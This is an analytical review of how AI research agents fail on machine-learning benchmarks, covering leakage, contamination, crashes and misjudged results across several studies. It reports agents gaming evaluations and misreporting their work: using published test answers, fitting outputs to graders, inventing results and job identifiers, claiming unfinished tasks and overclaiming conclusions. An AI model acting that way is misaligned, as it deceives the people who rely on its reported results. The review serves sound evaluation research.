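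The agents in the overfitting test also cheated in an obvious way, by training on the validation data. On Kaggle, an agent could overfit more subtly by keeping hundreds of tiny changes that each raised the score a little. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to model every such case. They also note that a backbone model's training data may have included some of the validation data, so information could reach the solution without passing through the description.

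Some Kaggle solutions are also hard to compress. Replacing one image network with another takes only a few tokens to describe, but thirty ensemble weights given to three decimal places take many more, as do thresholds such as the 0.99992 that one agent chose for classifying network traffic. If the compression account is right, the changes that take the most tokens to describe are the most likely to overfit.

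Both problems are worst on small datasets. The validation sets in the compression experiment had at least 5,000 examples. The retina task has only a few thousand graded photographs in total, so a validation set made from a tenth of them would have a few hundred. With 200 validation rows, the limits for the agent that learns only about improvements grow from 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points to about 12 and 23. Chance differences between scores also grow, and it becomes hard to tell whether a misleading score came from one unlucky measurement or from repeated selection.

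## When does a good test score hide a failure?

Researchers use the test score to expose misleading validation scores, but the test score can itself be too high. This happens when the agent's solution benefits from the test answers, or from examples very similar to the test examples, in a way that would be impossible on a new problem. The agent may obtain them during the run, for example by downloading a public dataset that contains the test rows. The backbone model, or a pretrained network that the agent downloads and adapts, may also have already been trained on the contest's data or its winning solutions. Researchers call this earlier exposure contamination.

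Comparing validation and test scores does not reveal a problem that raises both. When an agent's own script leaks validation labels, the validation score rises and the test score does not, so the gap reveals the leak. But suppose the agent builds its retina model on a network that someone has already trained on every graded photograph from the contest, including the validation and test photographs. Both scores might be 0.97 and the run would look like a success, but the model would do worse on photographs from a new clinic.

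### An audit of record-beating results

AIRS-Bench is a set of 20 machine-learning tasks taken from research papers. Each task has a dataset, a measure of success and a best published result, but agents get no baseline code (*AI Research Preference Models*, 2026). Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 three times on each task with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, eight H200 GPUs and about 72 hours.

AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11 tasks. The team then reviewed the solution code by hand, found no problem with 6 of these results and flagged the other 5. Excluding the flagged results lowers the share of tasks on which AIRA2 beat the record from 55% to 30%.

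The flagged results vary in seriousness. In the worst case, on a task about financial questions, the agent found published answers to the test questions, used them in its submission and got a perfect score. On a task about which noun a pronoun refers to, all three runs added a public set of labelled examples to their training data. AIRS-Bench uses these examples as its test set, but their source describes them as validation data, so using them may have looked like ordinary practice.

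On a code-generation task, every run used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data probably included the benchmark's problems or similar ones. Auditing the agent's code can't confirm this, because the code shows only which model the agent loaded.

The last two flagged tasks ask how pairs of sentences relate in meaning. The agent chose networks already trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On one task, the labels matched the network's so well that the agent kept the existing output layer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not count this as explicit leakage, but attribute the result more to the choice of network than to a better method.

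Four of the six clean results were on predicting properties of molecules, where AIRA2 cut the error by 8% to 29%. In the other two, it cut the error in rideshare forecasting by 10% and raised accuracy on Winogrande, another pronoun task, from 0.854 to 0.904. It achieved these gains mostly by combining several networks and adjusting how they trained, as Kaggle entrants do.

### Why the problems clustered in language and code

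All five flagged results came from the six record-beating tasks on language and code, and none from the five on molecules and forecasting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that every record-beating language or code task raised a concern, but they list Winogrande, a language task, as clean.

Differences in standard practice between fields probably explain most of the pattern. In language and code, an agent normally starts from a pretrained model, and many of the standard datasets can be downloaded with a single command. The pretrained model may have already been trained on the test examples or on a very similar task. For the molecular and forecasting tasks, AIRA2 trained its networks from scratch on the data supplied, so no earlier training could have helped them.

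A solution can have the same problem without beating a record. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension task, the agent chose a network already trained on a larger dataset that contained all of SQuAD. The solution reached 98.3% of the best published score.

AIRA2's hidden scoring does not stop the agent from downloading the labels from elsewhere or loading a network that has learned them.

### Answers in the benchmark's own files

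OpenAI lists four MLE-bench tasks in which the files given to the agent reveal test labels or make a perfect or nearly perfect score trivial to get. The tasks cover gesture recognition, smartphone positioning, kidney images and requests for free pizza. Winning all four medals this way, rather than none of them, would raise an agent's medal rate by 5.3 percentage points. OpenAI has postponed the fixes to a second version of the benchmark so that existing results remain comparable.

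Agents do not always exploit such a leak. AIRA2 with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview reached only the 5th percentile on the smartphone task after 24 hours, so it evidently gained nothing from the leak. Mistakes in the files can also make a task harder, as in the contest on magnetic interactions between atoms, where the file of molecular structures lacks the test molecules.

Many other test labels are public outside the benchmark, including those that MLE-bench took from Kaggle's training data. For at least four tasks, MLE-bench uses original test labels that became public after the contest. In the missing-word contest, the test sentences come from the public training file with one word removed from each, so any network trained on that file would have seen the complete sentences. Other people's datasets and trained networks may also include the benchmark's test rows. For this reason, *CoMind* (2025),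 a paper on an agent that draws on community knowledge, restricted its agent's access to public datasets on MLE-bench.

### The contamination tests of 2024

Chan and colleagues looked for contamination when they introduced MLE-bench, using GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold. They first measured how familiar the model was with each contest. A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to tokens in documents it has trained on. For a document of n tokens, the familiarity is

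F = (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. The team averaged F over the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners explaining their approach. Familiarity had no correlation with GPT-4o's performance.

They then rewrote all 75 task descriptions to remove each contest's name, references to Kaggle and any unnecessary text. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. It should have fallen more if the model had been matching familiar contests to remembered solutions. A plagiarism check also found no medal-winning submission more than 60% similar to any public notebook it covered.

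These results rule out a large effect for GPT-4o, but not a moderate one. Given the reported standard errors of 1.0 and 0.6 points, rewriting the descriptions could have lowered the medal rate by up to about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of its value. The team also rewrote only the descriptions, so an agent might still have recognised a contest from its data.

Models already showed signs of remembering some Kaggle material. GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of the Titanic dataset after seeing the first few. Chan and colleagues tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the service repeatedly blocked its output as recitation. They make no guarantees about later models.

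More recent evidence suggests that exposure varies greatly between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. For the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash, 96% of the problems leaked together with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. HumanEval problems are not Kaggle tasks, but if exposure to old Kaggle contests varies as much, comparing backbone models on those contests could favour the one with more exposure.

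The paper proposes recomputing a benchmark score with every leaked example marked wrong. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems and 30 of those 80 were leaked, its score falls from 80% to 50%. The new score is deliberately strict, since the model might have solved some of the 30 without the leak. The method works only if researchers can identify the leaked examples, which is harder when the model has learned a winning strategy than when it can repeat an answer.

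### Past contests and live ones

An open contest is a better test because nobody has published its winning solutions or test labels yet. *CoMind* included eight ongoing Kaggle contests. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to a 2026 conference, reports a larger comparison, with 4,016 completed runs on the 75 past contests in MLE-bench and 25 contests that were open to entries. All runs used DeepSeek-V3.2 and had a 24-hour limit. The main text lists one A100 GPU, but the appendix lists eight.

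Only 13 of the 25 are new contests with a deadline. The other 12 are permanent practice contests, some of them years old, for which public notebooks exist. The table shows how the results changed when the researchers altered one part of a simple agent that could revise its code up to ten times:

| Version of the agent | 75 past contests, medal rate | 13 new contests, mean percentile | 12 permanent contests, mean percentile |
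|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.4% | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| One attempt, no revisions | −33.7 points | −34.4 | −33.8 |
| Three cooperating agents | −8.3 points | −8.8 | −8.2 |
| Added log of past experiments | +1.4 points | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Added written plan | +0.7 points | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| No retrieval | −11.2 points | not tested | not tested |

The effects of revision, cooperation, logs and plans had the same direction and order on the new contests as on past ones. Retrieval, which lets the agent look up documentation and solutions to similar problems, added 11.2 points on past contests. The researchers did not test it on live contests, where they expected it to have no effect because there are no public solutions to find.

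The manuscript also claims that agents do much worse on live contests, but its data do not show this. It compares medal rates on past contests with percentile ranks on live ones, and acknowledges elsewhere that the two measures are not comparable.

The live scores also have weaknesses. Agents could see their public leaderboard scores while revising, and the final percentile came from the same leaderboard, so they received feedback that agents don't get in MLE-bench. The percentile also depends on when it is measured, and the baseline agent's mean percentile fell from 85.4 to 81.3 in 30 days as more people entered and improved their solutions.

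Among the past contests, the baseline agent won medals more often on older ones. Its medal rate was 58.9% on contests from before 2020, 54.2% for 2020 and 2021, and 50.7% for 2022 and 2023. The manuscript interprets this as a sign of memorisation. But agents have better pretrained networks than the entrants of 2018 had, which would produce the same trend without any memory of the contests. The figures are also doubtful. Weighted by the number of contests in each group, they average 53.8%, not the 52.4% in the main results, and MLE-bench contains more pre-2020 contests than the 18 the manuscript counts.

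### Failures that the scores leave out

In the same manuscript, 784 of 4,800 runs (16.3%) ended without a valid submission. Timeouts caused 27% of these failures and lack of memory caused 14%, so resource failures accounted for 41% of failures and 6.7% of all runs. These totals are approximate, because the counts for the individual versions of the agent add up to 752 failures in 4,725 runs.

The researchers left failed runs out of the mean percentile. The baseline agent failed in 10.3% of its runs. If it failed as often on the live contests and each failure counted as 0, its mean percentile there would fall from 81.3 to about 73. The manuscript combines past and live contests in its failure counts, so readers can't tell whether agents fail more often on live ones.

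A backbone model that remembers how people won a contest may fail less often. It has less need to work out what limits the score, so it has fewer chances to propose a hallucinated optimisation direction. A remembered notebook may include an image size and batch size that fitted on a Kaggle GPU, which would prevent some resource failures. It may also include a sound way to split the data, which would prevent some validation blindspots.

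Suppose an agent fails on 20% of unfamiliar tasks but only 5% of tasks it remembers. If it remembers 30% of a benchmark's tasks, its measured failure rate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%, almost a quarter below its rate on new tasks. These numbers are invented. None of the studies above measures the three failures on comparable old and new tasks.

### Whether rankings carry over

*AgentGA* (2026), a paper on an evolutionary agent tested on public Kaggle contests, argues that comparing scaffolds is safer than relying on a single score if every scaffold uses the same backbone model. The agent's scores reflect both the system and the public knowledge its model brings, but two systems with the same model start from the same knowledge.

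However, they may not use that knowledge equally. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that a longer search gives the model more chances to recall a public solution. If each attempt has a 2% chance of recalling one, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A scaffold that makes more attempts could then win more medals on old contests but have a smaller advantage on new ones.

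Retrieval could reverse the ranking of two systems. On past contests, the three cooperating agents with retrieval had a medal rate of 44.1%, while the single agent without retrieval had 41.2%. If retrieval has no effect on the new contests, the single agent would reach about the 79th percentile without it, compared with 70.4 for the cooperating agents. This is a prediction, since nobody ran the single agent without retrieval on those contests.

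The available evidence suggests that large differences between agents carry over from past to live results. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* also lists both sets of results for eight published agents, and their order is the same on both except that two pairs of neighbours swap places. But these agents used different backbone models and their medal rates ranged from 4.9% to 61.3%, so the stable order may mostly reflect the models. Rankings of scaffolds that are only a few points apart are more likely to change.

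### Using public knowledge as legitimate engineering

Good engineers read earlier solutions before they start. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge a practical case for letting agents use all available material. Agents could study winning solutions and try to improve on them, instead of reproducing old results without help. On this view, an agent that remembers a good approach to grading retinas has learned something useful, and a benchmark that penalised it for this would be measuring the wrong thing.

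The argument works for methods but not for test answers, because a method for one set of retinal photographs can help with another, while the grades of particular photographs are useless for any others. MLE-bench has a stricter rule that bans looking up solutions, but a model can still remember them.

The two sentence-comparison tasks in the AIRS-Bench audit fall in between. Choosing a network already trained on a closely related task is poor evidence that the agent can invent a method, but a company with a similar problem would want the agent to do so. The lookup on the financial questions would not help the company, because nobody has published the answers for its data.

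## How does the mix of failures change as models improve?

A type of failure can make up a growing part of all failures without becoming any more frequent. Suppose a weaker model crashes in 40 of 100 runs and a stronger one in 10, both have a validation blindspot in 10, and no run has more than one failure:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 runs | 40 | 10 |
| Validation blindspots per 100 runs | 10 | 10 |
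| Blindspots as a share of all failures | 20% | 50% |
| Blindspots as a share of runs that did not crash | 17% | 11% |

Blindspots rise from 20% to 50% of failures, but they still occur in 10% of all runs. The chance of a blindspot per completed run (last row) falls from 17% to 11%, because the stronger model completed 90 runs and the weaker model only 60. If that chance had stayed at 17%, the stronger model would have had 15 blindspots per 100 runs. Fewer crashes alone can therefore raise the blindspot rate, even if the agent checks its work just as well as before.

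The first MLE-bench results, from 2024, show this effect. With the AIDE scaffold, the share of runs that produced no submission file fell from 29% with GPT-4o to under 2% with o1-preview. The medal rate rose by only about eight points, so the share of runs that submitted a file but won no medal rose from about 62% to more than 81%.

### Crashes in AlphaLab

In early 2026, Hogan and colleagues ran their system, AlphaLab, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on four H100 GPUs, with up to 50 experiments per task. The first three rows of the table give the share of their experiments that failed. On the language-model task, an experiment failed if it produced no valid score. The last row gives the share of GPU programs with incorrect results.

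| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 38% (17 of 45) | 3% (1 of 37) |
| Traffic forecasting | under 5% | under 5% |
| Electricity forecasting | 55% | not reported |
| Writing fast GPU programs | 8.7% (9 of 103) | 13.6% (8 of 59) |

Compared with GPT-5.2, Opus does much better on one task, no better on another, and has a slightly higher error rate on the GPU programs. The paper's main results give different totals for the GPU programs (9 incorrect out of 119 for GPT-5.2 and 11 out of 87 for Opus), but Opus's error rate is still higher.

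The 55% on electricity forecasting came mainly from changes in version 2.9.1 of PyTorch, the library that the scripts used to train networks. For example, that version removed an option that makes a learning-rate schedule print its progress. A script that still passes the option stops with an error, even if the agent that wrote it reasons well about forecasting.

In their main text, Hogan and colleagues attribute the 38% to changes in PyTorch, but in their appendix they attribute it mostly to bugs in the evaluation code and failures of torch.compile, which speeds up a network by compiling it. Neither explanation involves a shortage of memory or time. They include running out of GPU memory among their examples of crashes but don't count it separately.

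The gap between 38% and 3% is also less certain than the number of experiments suggests. One incompatible function can break many experiments in the same campaign, so the 45 experiments are not independent tests. GPT-5.2 also ran at low reasoning effort in most campaigns. The comparison shows that one set-up crashed much more often than another, probably in large part because its model didn't know the installed software.

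AlphaLab's failure analysis also covers misleading scores and poor strategy, but for these it gives examples instead of rates. In the electricity forecasting task, several of GPT-5.2's forecast errors were so low that the team suspects data leakage. The system flagged these results in its progress reports but did not automatically remove them. In the traffic forecasting task, some GPT-5.2 scores came from quick trials on 10 cases instead of the full 6,034.

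The main example of poor strategy is Opus's work on traffic forecasting, where it settled on one type of network after about ten experiments. It later used 14 of its 50 experiments to try corrections to the finished forecasts, none of which helped much. Its best error was still lower than GPT-5.2's in the main results, so it is unknown how much settling early hurt its results.

In these examples, misleading scores did not come only from stronger models. GPT-5.2 crashed more often than Opus on the language-model task and also produced the suspicious scores on the other two tasks. AlphaLab's worst bug in scoring came from the much smaller GPT-5.1-mini.

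### An audit of 100 research tasks

A better test is to apply one set of failure categories to several backbone models on the same tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, published in August 2026, does this with 45 categories, eight models and 100 tasks, in 800 runs.

The 100 tasks come from published papers in seven scientific fields. Thirty have an explicit score to improve, and the other 70 are open questions, such as whether volcanic ash buries enough carbon to offset an eruption's emissions. On these, agents also searched the literature, wrote a report and reviewed it. Each run had a four-hour limit. Most of this work goes well beyond building a predictive model, so the results apply only partly to Kaggle tasks.

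A judging agent assigned 12,712 labels, about 16 per run. The audit sorts its categories into four groups:

| Group | Typical failure | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Taking shortcuts, or claiming more than the results support | 33.5% |
| Grounding | Making claims that the agent's own code or data contradict | 31.0% |
| Depth of reasoning | Considering too few explanations, or not acting on a known flaw | 27.6% |
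| Engineering robustness | Crashes, broken commands, missing output files | 7.9% |

The first three groups make up 92.1% of the labels, but that share depends on how finely the audit divides each group. Engineering has only 7 of the 45 categories, and a run counts at most once in each. On average, a category from the first three groups applied to 39% of runs and an engineering category to 18%, a ratio of about two to one, which is much smaller than 92 to 8.

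A single mistake can also fall under several labels. In one task, an agent had to test whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. The network it trained had an R² of 0.076, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. It still opened its report by claiming that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower, although it called this finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. The broken baseline could count as a poor comparison, an overclaim, and a flaw that the agent found but did not fix.

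That last category is the most common in the audit, at 82.5% of runs. In these runs, agents recognised a serious problem but reported the conclusion unchanged. "Misjudging their own results" is therefore an imprecise name for this failure, because the agents often judged their results correctly but didn't act on that judgement.

Agents also recognised the right priority and then worked on something else. One agent had to recover physical quantities from simulated data in six problems, and its score was the mean improvement over published results. It scored between −2.4 and +0.9 on five problems and −12.1 on the sixth. The agent identified the sixth as the dominant problem and made one failed attempt to improve it. It then raised its score from 0.38 to 0.79 on a problem where it already beat the published result, which added 0.07 to the mean. Recovering a tenth of the deficit on the sixth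 problem would have added 0.20.

### What counts as an engineering failure

The engineering group includes more than crashes. In a weather-forecasting task, an agent running on Qwen3.7 Max repaired a script that had crashed because two arrays had different shapes. The repaired script ran, but its error formula still divided by the wrong dimension of the data. The agent therefore reported an error of 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9, too high by a factor of √(240/121), or 1.41. The audit classifies this as an engineering failure, but it is a bug in the scoring code, like the one in the LMSYS contest.

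Running out of memory or time also has no separate category. The computer had B300 GPUs with about 288 GB of memory each, twelve times as much as MLE-bench's standard A10, so memory failures were probably rarer than in a typical Kaggle run. The 7.9% therefore does not estimate how often agents exceed their resources.

In one run, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 planned its resources carefully and still delivered nothing. Its task was to predict from ultrasound recordings how well the heart pumps. Its first speed test gave 14.67 seconds per training step. The agent correctly attributed this to one-off start-up work, measured again and got 0.10 seconds. It then repeated the test with real data, got 0.22 seconds per batch and lowered its estimate of training speed.

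After this careful dry run, the agent started the training in the background and ended its turn, relying on a scheduled wake-up to continue. The session closed before the wake-up, ending the training process, and the agent never submitted a prediction.

### Eight models under the same categories

Each model attempted every task once, so the number of runs with a given failure is also a percentage. The two middle columns add up labels across categories, and a run can have several labels. The models are ordered by their engineering labels.

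| Backbone model | Engineering labels | All other labels | Engineering share | Runs with circular validation | Runs with a known flaw left unfixed | Runs with invented results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 1,331 | 4.7% | 65 | 84 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85 | 1,610 | 5.0% | 74 | 60 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 1,388 | 6.3% | 68 | 82 | 3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 109 | 1,508 | 6.7% | 74 | 84 | 19 |
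| GLM 5.2 | 125 | 1,285 | 8.9% | 64 | 84 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 145 | 1,471 | 9.0% | 72 | 87 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 170 | 1,509 | 10.1% | 66 | 87 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 210 | 1,608 | 11.6% | 69 | 92 | 36 |

Opus has 69% fewer engineering labels than Qwen and 17% fewer labels of all other kinds, a difference of 277 labels. Because the gap is proportionally larger for engineering labels, the other kinds make up a larger share of Opus's total, at 95.3% compared with 88.4% for Qwen. This larger share is not evidence that Opus reasons worse than Qwen.

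Across the eight models, those with fewer engineering labels tended to have slightly fewer labels of other kinds too (correlation +0.45). If models that crashed less made more errors of judgement instead, the correlation should be negative. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is a clear exception, with few engineering labels and the most labels of other kinds.

Circular validation means testing a claim in a way that cannot fail, for example on artificial data that the agent built to show the expected effect. Depending on the model, the audit found it in 64 to 74 of 100 runs. Each count has a standard error of almost 5, so chance alone could produce this spread. The audit provides no evidence that stronger models do this more or less often.

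Other failures of judgement vary more between models. The Claude models Opus and Sonnet invented results in 3 runs each, compared with 36 for Qwen. The judge found Opus's self-review superficial in 18 runs, compared with 60 for GPT-5 mini.

Two categories show the opposite pattern. Opus overclaimed in 86 runs and GPT-5 mini in 69. Opus also reasoned backwards from a conclusion it had already chosen in 55 runs, compared with 19 for GPT-5 mini. These two comparisons best support the idea that stronger models have more trouble with judgement, but they were picked from 45 categories. GPT-5 mini also stopped too early in 44 runs, compared with 7 for Opus, so it had fewer finished analyses in which to overclaim.

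The category closest to a validation blindspot combines data leakage with fitting the output to the grader. In one such case, the agent was supposed to learn the solution of an equation from examples, but the task description happened to state the exact formula. The agent submitted that formula without training anything.

The judge found this kind of failure in 81 of the 800 runs (10.1%). The audit associates fitting to the grader with the 30 tasks that have an explicit score. If all 81 cases came from those tasks, the rate there would be 34%.

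GPT-5 mini and Qwen had the fewest cases of fitting a submission to the grader, with 2 and 3, while Opus had 9 and Gemini had 17. GPT-5 mini and Qwen also had the most engineering labels, and an agent needs a working submission before it can fit one to the grader. Their low counts could therefore reflect greater honesty or fewer opportunities, and we can't tell which because the audit doesn't include the rate among completed runs.

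### How the labels were assigned

Claude Opus 5 acted as the judge. It read each run's code, logs, data and report, and could rerun calculations. The researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on 50 runs, and agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same model read the transcript in a single pass without the files, agreement was only 0.53, and it found 63.5% of the failures that the experts had marked, compared with 80.7% for the full procedure.

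The number of misjudgements found depends on how thoroughly someone looks, whereas most crashes leave an error message or a missing file that is easy to count. A later study could find more misjudgements than an earlier one because its inspection was better, even if the agents had not become worse. Comparisons within the audit avoid this problem because the same judge examined every model.

The judge also normally had to list at least 28 issues per analysis, including at least ten about execution and at least three each about interpretation, writing and self-review. An automatic check rejected any analysis that fell short, and the judge then had to write a new one with at least five more issues. The check accepted fewer issues for runs that failed early, for example because of an infrastructure fault.

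Under this rule, the judge had to list ten execution issues even for a run without crashes, so it had to look for subtler faults such as circular validation. This quota alone could produce much of the similarity between models. The judge also had to give evidence for every issue, such as a line in the log, which makes invented issues less likely, but evidence that a flaw exists does not show that it affected the conclusion.

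The audit reports the judge's agreement with the experts only for all runs combined, so readers can't check whether the judge was equally accurate on each model's work. It also describes its labels for depth of reasoning as less reliable than the rest, and the 82.5% figure for known flaws left unfixed comes from those labels.

The instructions to the agents probably raised that figure too. The published prompt includes instructions to add a review naming the weakest point in the argument and to hedge the conclusion honestly when the evidence is weak, but the review step includes no instruction to fix the flaw. Gemini's lower count of 60 is not clearly a better result, since the judge called its review superficial in 54 runs, and an agent that notices fewer flaws has fewer known flaws to leave unfixed.

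The audit concludes that the cause lies in the models, because the same failures recur in all eight. But all eight worked from the same instructions, and no set-up had a program that rejected a report when the report's own review contradicted it. The audit acknowledges that it did not test whether a better scaffold could solve the problem.

### What a company's agent got wrong

Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, give the scaffold more of the credit and the blame. Their agent, A-MLE, works on the models that Meta uses to rank advertisements. It proposes changes, trains the new versions and writes up the results, and engineers review its work at each stage. The team lists five recurring failures without counting them, so its account provides neither rates nor shares:

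- The agent called functions that do not exist in the training software. Checks caught these calls before training began, but still used computing time.
- The agent's gains sometimes disappeared because engineers had updated the baseline in the meantime.
- The agent mistook temporary infrastructure faults for failed training and gave up on promising candidates.
- The agent promoted candidates on the result of a single random seed when the scores varied enough to need repeated runs.
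- Weaker backbone models invented identifiers for training jobs and claimed to have completed tasks that they had not done.

The third failure involves both engineering and judgement. It starts with an infrastructure fault, but the loss comes from the agent's explanation of that fault. Researchers who put engineering and judgement failures in separate categories would have to choose one or count the event twice.

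Promoting a candidate on one seed is a clear case of misjudging a result, because the gains are small. In one exploration, A-MLE reduced a model's error by 0.44%, a difference that variation between seeds could plausibly produce or hide. The team added a rule that automatically repeats a run when its results vary too much, and reports that this substantially reduced the problem. The rule is part of the scaffold, so this error can become more or less frequent without any change to the backbone model.

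The team also swapped backbone models while keeping the tools and the agent's procedure fixed. On tasks such as launching two training jobs, waiting for them to finish and comparing the results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its successors, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 all achieved average completion scores in the high 90s. The other models could not do this work at all, because they invented job identifiers or did not wait for jobs to finish. Success on these tasks seems to require a minimum level of ability rather than improve gradually as models get better. Every model named in the comparison dates from 2025 or earlier.

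Above that minimum, which models appeared to search well depended on the wording of the prompt. With a basic prompt asking for open-ended improvements, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 explored most aggressively. With a stressful, competitive prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found the largest improvement of any configuration, while GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of its earlier gains.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the scaffold affects reliability more than the model's reasoning does. In one test, an agent with tools and knowledge specific to Meta's systems correctly answered 68% of questions about operating a model, compared with 16% for a general machine-learning agent. That supports part of their conclusion, but the weaker models couldn't run a training job at all, so a good scaffold can't replace a capable model.

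### Do stronger models fail more by misjudging their results?

There is fairly good evidence that stronger models crash less. Missing submissions fell sharply between GPT-4o and o1-preview, Opus had far fewer failures labelled as engineering problems than most other models in the audit, and A-MLE's weaker models could not run training jobs. On Terminal-Bench, only the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they gave wrong answers. AlphaLab's GPU programs are an exception, and its figures of 38% and 55% show that an unfamiliar library version can matter more than general ability.

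The second half of the claim is true of shares of failures, but there is little evidence that it is true of failure rates. When a model rarely crashes, most of its remaining failures are of other kinds. In the audit, some of these other failures were about equally common in all eight models, some were much rarer in the Claude models, and a few were more common in Opus. Most of the evidence fits the simpler account that crashes decline quickly as models improve, while errors of judgement decline slowly or not at all.

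Two other large comparisons do not establish how the mix of failures changes as models improve. *Reasoning as Gradient* compared ten backbone models by medal rate, which does not show why a run failed. The study of idea diversity covered six models, but its experiment on valid submissions used only DeepSeek R1.

The claim would be well supported if judges who did not know which model they were assessing found more validation blindspots per completed run in stronger models, on the same tasks and in the same scaffold. It would be wrong if that rate fell along with the crashes.

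The audit did not include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude 5.5 models, but the hospital task in *LeakBench* allows a small comparison between older and newer models. When told to predict at admission, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o often used columns filled in after admission, while GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash never did. Without that instruction, both newer models always used those columns. Newer models may be better at following a stated rule about the data, but in these runs they did not work out the rule for themselves.
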